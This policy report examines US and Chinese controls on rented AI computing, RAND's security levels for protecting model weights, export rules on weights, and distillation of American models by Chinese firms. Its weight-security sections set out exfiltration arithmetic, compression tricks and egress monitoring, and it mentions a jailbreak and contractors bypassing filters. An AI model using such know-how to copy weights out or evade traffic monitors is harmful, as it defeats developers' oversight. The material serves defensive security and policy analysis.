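A less restrictive approach is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

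Identity checks would show the government who rents computing power without stopping anyone from renting it. The 2024 proposal would also not have covered deals like Tencent's if the Japanese provider was renting out its own chips rather than reselling an American company's service. The November rule covers such a provider because it applies to the chips wherever they go.

Unlike those two measures, the Remote Access Security Act would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. BIS could then require licenses for cloud services themselves, including those that run on chips inside the United States, and impose civil and criminal penalties on American or foreign companies that broke the rules. The act would not require BIS to restrict anything, so its effect would depend on the regulations BIS issued.

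| Measure | What the provider must do | Does it cover chips in the United States? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Verify foreign customers and report some training runs | Yes | Not final when the Biden administration left office |
| November 2026 rule | Investigate customers and get a license to supply D:5 companies above 12 million TPP | No | In force since November 19, open to comment |
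| Remote Access Security Act | Follow any licensing rules BIS writes for remote access | Yes | Passed the House, not law |

An earlier version of the act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Tan reports that the current version has bipartisan support but faces objections from industry groups and foreign governments. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. After the November rule, in practice the act would mainly add control over computing inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center there and use it from abroad.

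Any of these measures would put most of the work on cloud companies. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. Checking every customer would also be wasteful, since most cloud customers store files or stream video. Tan suggests starting with strict checks on companies already on US blacklists and any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

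### Monitoring rentals or cutting them off

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule for closing a loophole that China had exploited "for years," according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The case for closing it is that developers can train a model on chips they don't own, so a ban on sales achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips.

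Early reports suggest that Chinese companies depend on rented computing. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Z.AI delay is weaker evidence because the model was already late, partly since American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, while the rule allows small rentals, and larger ones with a license.

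Suppliers began to pull back before the rule came out. Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule came out, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of those delays and cancellations are probably due to the separate license requirement for chips going to five high-risk countries.

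Critics of the restrictions argue that the United States is better off when Chinese laboratories rent chips that it can monitor. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that when the laboratories rent chips outside China, American companies earn the profits, the US government can watch what the laboratories are doing and cut them off almost instantly, and the laboratories have slightly less reason to use Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions, but prefer an approach like the AI Diffusion Rule's. Tan adds that US surveillance law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

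The critics are right about the power to cut off access, since the November rule uses it. Their argument about monitoring is weaker. The surveillance power that Tan describes applies to American providers, but Tencent rented from a Japanese one. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably chose third countries because Washington can collect less information there than in the United States. Most providers also say they don't look at their customers' work. The government may therefore be losing less visibility than the critics suggest, at least from rentals outside the United States. It would lose more if the work moved to data centers in China.

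Monitored renting would need conditions that most existing contracts probably lack, such as usage logs, reports of large training runs and access for inspectors. BIS could impose these conditions now, because it reviews license applications for rentals case by case. Tan warns that the government can impose cloud controls "only once" and would give up future leverage by doing so too early, but BIS would keep some leverage under the rule because it can still approve, refuse or decline to renew each license. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so it gives Chinese companies a reason to rent where American agencies can see the most, though that visibility may well deter them.

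### Using a finished model

A company that rents chips decides what software they run, so it can train a new model and take the weights away. If it instead uses a finished model that someone else runs, it sends in questions and gets answers, and the provider chooses the model and can refuse requests.

The November rule is mainly about rented chips. A Chinese bank that uses a chatbot hosted in Japan doesn't control the chips behind it, and BIS's older opinions on hosted software suggest that the bank has not received an export. The rule could still apply to a very large chatbot customer, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power.

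Under the rule, whether a provider needs a license depends on who receives the computing power, not on who developed the model. If a Chinese laboratory rents 1,000 B200s in Japan to serve Japanese users, the laboratory is the customer, and the provider needs a license. If a Japanese company downloads the same laboratory's published weights and runs them for the same users on the same chips, the provider doesn't need one. The rule therefore gives Chinese laboratories another reason to publish their weights and let foreign companies run their models. It also doesn't stop a customer from copying a finished model by training another model on its answers.

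## Can developers keep model weights from being stolen?

Anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips used for it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4.

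Running a stolen model takes few chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on two servers with eight chips each. A hundred copies would take 1,600 chips, fewer than the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented in Indonesia. That many copies could be enough for a team of hackers or weapons researchers, who could also remove the developer's safety measures. Serving hundreds of millions of people would take far more chips, so chip controls would still limit how widely the thief could use the model. They would also make it hard to train a successor, and the stolen model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

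RAND counts one or possibly two permanent leaks of models that were among the best in the world at the time, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and sorted 38 kinds of attack into nine classes. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and pressure on people through bribery or extortion. A strong defense against one class doesn't make up for a weak defense against another, since a company with flawless software can still lose its weights if someone bribes a technician.

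RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted in transit; outside security reviews |
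| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, background checks, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

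The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the last two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed guesses about what would work, and no company has tested a complete level 5 system.

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. For level 4, it asked less of governments, mainly counterintelligence help, if possible, in vetting people with direct access to the weights. In a later essay for IFP, RAND's researchers described a much larger government role. Government hackers would test companies' defenses every quarter, using techniques that commercial testers can't replicate, and intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned thefts. The Defense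 or Energy Department would also lead construction of government-owned data centers secure enough for level 5, costing tens of billions of dollars.

### Limiting what can leave the building

One defense works against network theft no matter how the attacker got in. If a data center can send out only 10 GB, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over its network. The time needed to copy a model is:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ outgoing bits per second

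A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, is 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, or about 93 days at one megabit a second.

A limit of one megabit a second would let out nearly four copies of the model a year. RAND suggests much stricter limits. At security level 3, staff who run their own code on the weights could take out less than 1% of the model's size a year. At level 4, hardware would limit total outgoing traffic to about 5% of the model's size a year.

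But a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, which halves the file, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also argues that compression makes theft more practical. RAND advises developers to assume that the part worth stealing is at most a tenth of the full size.

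| Outgoing limit | Full model (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 5% of full size a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1% of full size a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

Even on the cautious assumption, the 5% limit would delay a thief by two years, and the model would be out of date by then. But customers' answers have to leave through the same connection. At about four bytes a token, a customer who receives 100 tokens a second uses 3.2 kilobits a second. The 5% limit is about 13 kilobits a second, enough for four such customers at once, while a gigabit a second could serve about 300,000. RAND would allow a separate limit for each protected server or site, but an attacker inside several of them could take a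 different part of the model from each.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that a model used by only a few hundred researchers could run under a tight limit, but a popular chatbot could not without major changes.

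*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes two such changes. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can compress the answers and tighten the limit without hurting customers. A developer could also keep its most capable model behind an especially tight limit and have it send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. The second change would save far more data, but customers would get less of the stronger model's ability.

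A limit on outgoing data also gives the developer time to notice a theft, if someone is checking the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends monitoring the traffic and letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. It adds that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

None of this stops an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND's level 3 therefore bars even trusted staff from reading the weights directly, except on an isolated network that no more than 50 people can use, and only 20 people could make full copies. At level 4, nobody could bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Developers still have to move whole models themselves when they open a new data center, and RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each transfer.

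Limits on data transfers don't protect secrets that people can pass on in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five matching levels for protecting the know-how behind AI models, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A thief who steals know-how still has to train a model, so this gets around chip controls less completely than stealing weights does, but it can help the thief do more with the same chips.

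### Where the companies stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a slightly higher estimate, placing frontier companies at roughly level 3.

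Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider can't see how many people are able to copy the weights, but it doesn't change the conclusion about states. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that it did not protect Claude Opus 4 and more capable models well enough. Its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers combining several previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

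Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger security and limits on misuse for Claude Opus 4. The label can be confusing because "AI Safety Level 3" comes from Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The IFP essay found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for some models that could help cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies cover weight security, though a policy can do so without committing the company to stopping theft by a state.

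There is also some evidence of lapses in practice. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a level 5 standard, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's level 2 rules out. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The contractors didn't get the weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out from an outside tip, so a careful spy would probably be harder to catch.

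None of these accounts describes a state stealing a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

### Building toward level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this doesn't mean they endorse it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

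It would put a company's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves," each in a single building, with a physical cap on how much data can leave. Only approved and signed code could run there. Larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could get around this by exchanging their training updates by courier once a day.

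The draft starts with the measures that take longest, such as new buildings and new chips. Current chips are a problem because the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial security designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

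The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, the models most worth stealing could be built before the facilities designed to protect them. The isolated network is also for training and internal use, so it doesn't protect a model that serves the public.

### Weights in foreign data centers

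Until a developer can protect a model it offers to the public from theft by states, it has to be careful about where it runs the model. An American company that serves customers from a data center in Malaysia or the Gulf usually has to keep a full copy of the weights there. Every additional site gives thieves another chance. If each of ten sites independently had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

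Unlike an ordinary hacker, a host government can send police into the building, threaten local employees or order a utility to let its agents in. RAND's list of physical attacks includes military takeover. Its security levels mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

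Who owns the data center also matters. RAND's level 3 requires machines that no other organization shares and bars outside services from accessing the weights. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet level 4. An American developer that rents space from a local operator abroad may therefore have less protection than one that runs its own building there, though both are subject to local law.

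Encrypting the weights helps if somebody seizes a server that is switched off and the developer holds the key elsewhere. It helps less while the model is running, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights by keeping them inside a secure part of the chip. But RAND found in 2024 that the versions available on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues still listed this as a weakness in 2026. Someone who controls the building can take as long as they like over such an attack.

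The simplest precaution is to keep the most capable models at home and serve foreign customers over the internet. Light in fiber takes about 0.14 seconds to go from Singapore to San Francisco and back, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds to generate. Developers could still put older or weaker models abroad. Keeping the best models at home would disappoint governments that want frontier AI running on their own territory, and it wouldn't suit customers who can't legally send their data overseas. It would also leave foreign data centers with less valuable work, so a rule that encourages American companies to build abroad should at least distinguish between exporting servers alone and exporting them with the best weights.

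### Security, speed and openness

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow development. Researchers are used to trying new software whenever they like, but under the level 5 draft they would have to wait for testing and approval before running it on the weights.

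Tighter security would hinder interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. RAND points out that popular interpretability and debugging tools give users full access to the weights and so fail its level 3 requirements. Outside researchers would probably lose access first, since they are the easiest to exclude, and that would make it harder to check a company's claims about its models independently.

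The opposite argument is that speed gains a country little if its rivals can copy the result. If tight security slowed a company by 10%, it would lose about five weeks a year. That matters in a close race, but a single theft could give a competitor a model that took much longer to develop. The case for security is weaker if the measures don't work, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the ones that reduce productivity the most.

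Companies also have reasons to spend less on security than would be best for everyone else. The IFP essay notes that they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and that a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind competitors that don't. A common legal requirement would reduce this competitive disadvantage, at least among American companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results of their safety tests.

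The SL5 Task Force and the IFP essay propose a compromise they call "optionality." Companies and governments would prepare the buildings, chips and procedures now but switch to the strictest rules only when a model justified them. The Task Force wants the switch to take no more than six months. This would preserve most of the speed and openness of current research, and it seems sensible for preparations that take years. But somebody would have to predict a dangerous model at least six months before it existed, because stricter rules can't recover weights a thief has already copied.

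## Can the law stop models from being exported, published or imitated?

A model can also reach foreigners without being stolen. Its developer can copy the weights to a data center abroad or publish them for anyone to download, and a competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers. The United States wrote an export rule for weights sent abroad but never enforced it. US export law does not restrict publication and can do little to stop imitation.

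### The license for closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chips, also created the first US export control category for model weights, 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that anyone who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards more easily, and that a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's abilities permanently.

The category covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. On H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 14 weeks on 30,000 chips. That is about 25 times the chip time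 DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model.

Companies based in the United States or its 18 closest partners could have held such weights in most of the world without a license, if they met security conditions. BIS would have reviewed license applications for other companies with a presumption of denial. For example, Microsoft could have kept a controlled model in Brazil, but a Brazilian company normally could not have obtained a copy.

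The rule also covered the weights of models above the threshold that companies abroad trained on chips subject to US export controls. A French developer with Nvidia servers in Paris could have needed US permission to send its own model to an Indian customer.

BIS exempted published weights, along with versions of them trained further with up to 2 × 10^25 operations (a fifth of the threshold), or more in some cases. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have much reason to steal them. The control on every model was therefore temporary. If open models trailed closed ones by six months, a new closed model would have needed a license for little more than six months.

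BIS never enforced the category and removed it on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. General export law still restricts dealings with embargoed countries and weapons programs, but no category now specifically covers frontier model weights. A Malaysian company needs a US license to import the servers, but not to import the model that would run on them.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

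The United States first applied an export control to a model on June 12, 2026, when BIS sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the order cited a possible "jailbreak," a way of getting around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

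The order went much further than 4E091, which had let people use models over the internet and had exempted the foreign employees of American companies. It was also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing view that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export.

The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. That may be right, but the order also secured new safeguards and may have ended because it had achieved its purpose.

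Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. A hosted model is an exception in one respect, because the developer keeps the only copy and can cut off all users at once, but in June the difficulty was cutting off only foreigners.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and run, and advertised it as free of borders. The order can't have caused the release, because building a model takes longer than a day, but it gave Z.ai a strong selling point.

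### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

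| Control | Weights sent abroad | Use over the internet | Published weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US category 4E091 | License above 10^26 operations, with exceptions | Free | Exempt | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | License for any foreign person | License for any foreign person | Neither model had published weights | Lifted after nearly three weeks |
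| China's draft list | Controlled for restricted models | Free | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports | Draft, with advance registration |

The Chinese draft resembles 4E091 more than the June order does. Both governments tried to control the model file while leaving companies free to sell access to the model, so that companies keep the revenue and customers get no file to copy. Both also allowed open models, though perhaps to different degrees. If simplified licensing applies to new releases, Beijing could delay or refuse the publication of a model it considered too valuable to give away, a step the US rule did not include.

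### Why published weights fall outside export law

US export regulations don't apply to most technology and software that is "published," meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The exclusion protects scientific exchange and reflects the fact that a license requirement can't keep a foreign government from reading what is public.

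Because published weights were excluded from 4E091, a company would have needed a license to send a frontier model to one hospital in India, but could have posted the same file for the whole world without one. BIS defended this in January 2025 on the grounds that no open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now."

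The exclusion is partly a policy choice, and BIS has narrowed it before. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled certain files that machines can use to make gun parts, once they are posted online. It could try to control published model weights too. A developer who wanted to publish would then probably sue, relying on 1990s encryption cases.

### What the encryption cases decided

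In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to justify a refusal in court.

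The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in Bernstein v. Department of Justice so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. The case therefore did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite it as if it had. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what a program does. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment limits export controls on code.

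Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. The Bernstein panel stressed that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Nobody reads weights this way, because a reader could learn almost nothing from the numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, which is a large part of what the First Amendment protects in science.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Based on the Bernstein panel's objections, those protections would be clear criteria, a short deadline and quick court review. A presumption of denial like the one in 4E091 would probably be hard to defend in court if BIS applied it to publication.

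AI is easier to control than encryption in one respect. A single student could write an encryption program, so the government faced an unlimited number of potential publishers. Only a few dozen companies at most can train a model near the frontier. A government could watch all of those on its own territory, but many are in other countries.

### What remains after a release

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't fix, monitor or withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. They can still delete their own copy and put stricter terms on the next version. If researchers find that a hosted model will help design a pathogen, the company can change it for every user that day. If they find the same about a published model, everyone who has a copy learns what it can do.

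Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints are the large number of chips needed to train a model, the decision to release it, the website that distributes the file, and the chips users need to run it.

Controlling the training chips is the most promising of these, because it takes effect before there is a model to copy. It can delay the next open model, but it has no effect on models already released. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that's true, they could still give defenders more time to prepare for the next release.

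Requiring a US license to publish model weights would do little to control the most capable models. The leading American companies already keep their best weights closed, and the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Those Chinese models trail the best closed models on the market by some months, and they are further behind the strongest unreleased American models. A license requirement would mainly stop American companies from offering an open-weight alternative to Chinese models.

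The United States could instead claim authority over Chinese weights trained on American chips, as it did under 4E091. It has little power to punish a Chinese company for posting a file in China, but it could threaten American websites that carry the file or companies that use it. Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, is American. But Chinese sites distribute many of the same models, and a determined user can get a terabyte file from almost anywhere.

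The remaining option is to restrict the chips used to run the model. The 16 H100s needed for a trillion-weight model cost roughly $540,000 at their 2022 release price, and a 4-bit copy needs only half as many. BIS's rule on rented computing starts at about 760 H100s. A government could therefore make it difficult to serve a banned model to millions of people, but not to a team of 20. Restricting chips is a reasonable way to address propaganda, censorship or commercial dependence, which involve large numbers of users. It does little about biological weapons or hacking, where a few users are enough to cause harm.

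Khawam's thesis is therefore strongest for controls that apply before a release. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open weights. A government could probably keep open weights out of large companies and public agencies, which have lawyers and auditors, but keeping them off private servers would require searches that few democracies would accept.

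MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes that Chinese models face the same mandatory safety tests as all others. This is fairer than a ban by nationality and gives developers a way to comply. Tests of open models, though, should assume that users will remove the safeguards, because some will. A model that passes only because it refuses dangerous requests would be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

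### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes concern companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. In the original form of distillation, the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities, and training reduces this quantity:

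loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the token the teacher chose, so the student is trained on the loss −log q(chosen token) instead. Averaged over enough answers, the two losses are equivalent, because the teacher chooses tokens according to p. A competitor can therefore make up for not seeing the probabilities by collecting more answers.

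Distillation trains one model on another model's answers. It doesn't require the original model's weights or training data, so protecting them doesn't prevent it, and any useful answer that a developer sells could be used as a training example.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, three American companies said that others had been distilling their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude from more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its model Gemini, Lawfare reports.

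The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander," PC Gamer reported.

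On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

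U.S. agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The warning is weaker on the Chinese government's role. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness," but SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The agencies also don't publish the logs outsiders would need to check the numbers.

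The section on DeepSeek lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used these two American models to train the original R1, which alarmed investors and Washington.

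The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was a poor measure of what the model cost to develop, with or without distillation.

### What a student can learn

The distilled answers were too few to have replaced the general training in which a model learns language and facts. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 16 to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 500 to 900 times as many.

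Anthropic's 16 million exchanges could have mattered a great deal in the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much a model can learn from relatively few examples. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, while a similar model that learned by trial and error solved 47%. The 16 million exchanges would be 20 times as many examples, though divided among three companies.

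Distillation works much less well when the student model is weak. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and skill showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models had mostly learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. Distillation probably works better now because student models have become much stronger, but a company still needs to start with a good model of its own.

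Distillation also doesn't give a developer the teacher's architecture, its training methods or the chips to serve customers. The student can learn only abilities that show up in the answers the developer collected. It can still surpass its teacher on some tasks if the developer follows distillation with trial-and-error training, especially in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results. This extra training takes a lot of computing power, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't eliminate it.

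Anthropic argues that models built by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, Fox News reports. This seems right unless the developer adds its own safeguards, because a competitor wants useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. The danger is greater if the distilled model is then published, since abilities that an American company offered only through a monitored service could appear months later in a file that anyone can modify.

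### Can anyone stop distillation?

Export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because requiring a license for each answer a model gives would be absurd. AI developers' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models, but a breach of contract is hard to pursue in a Chinese court. Creating fraudulent accounts may be a crime, but American prosecutors can't reach most of the people responsible. The government could still put companies that distill American models on trade blacklists, which would matter most to those that need American chips or customers.

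Most of the work therefore falls to the AI companies. The three agencies recommend that the companies look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and give suspected distillers less useful answers without telling them. Sharing helps because a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts and several providers. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

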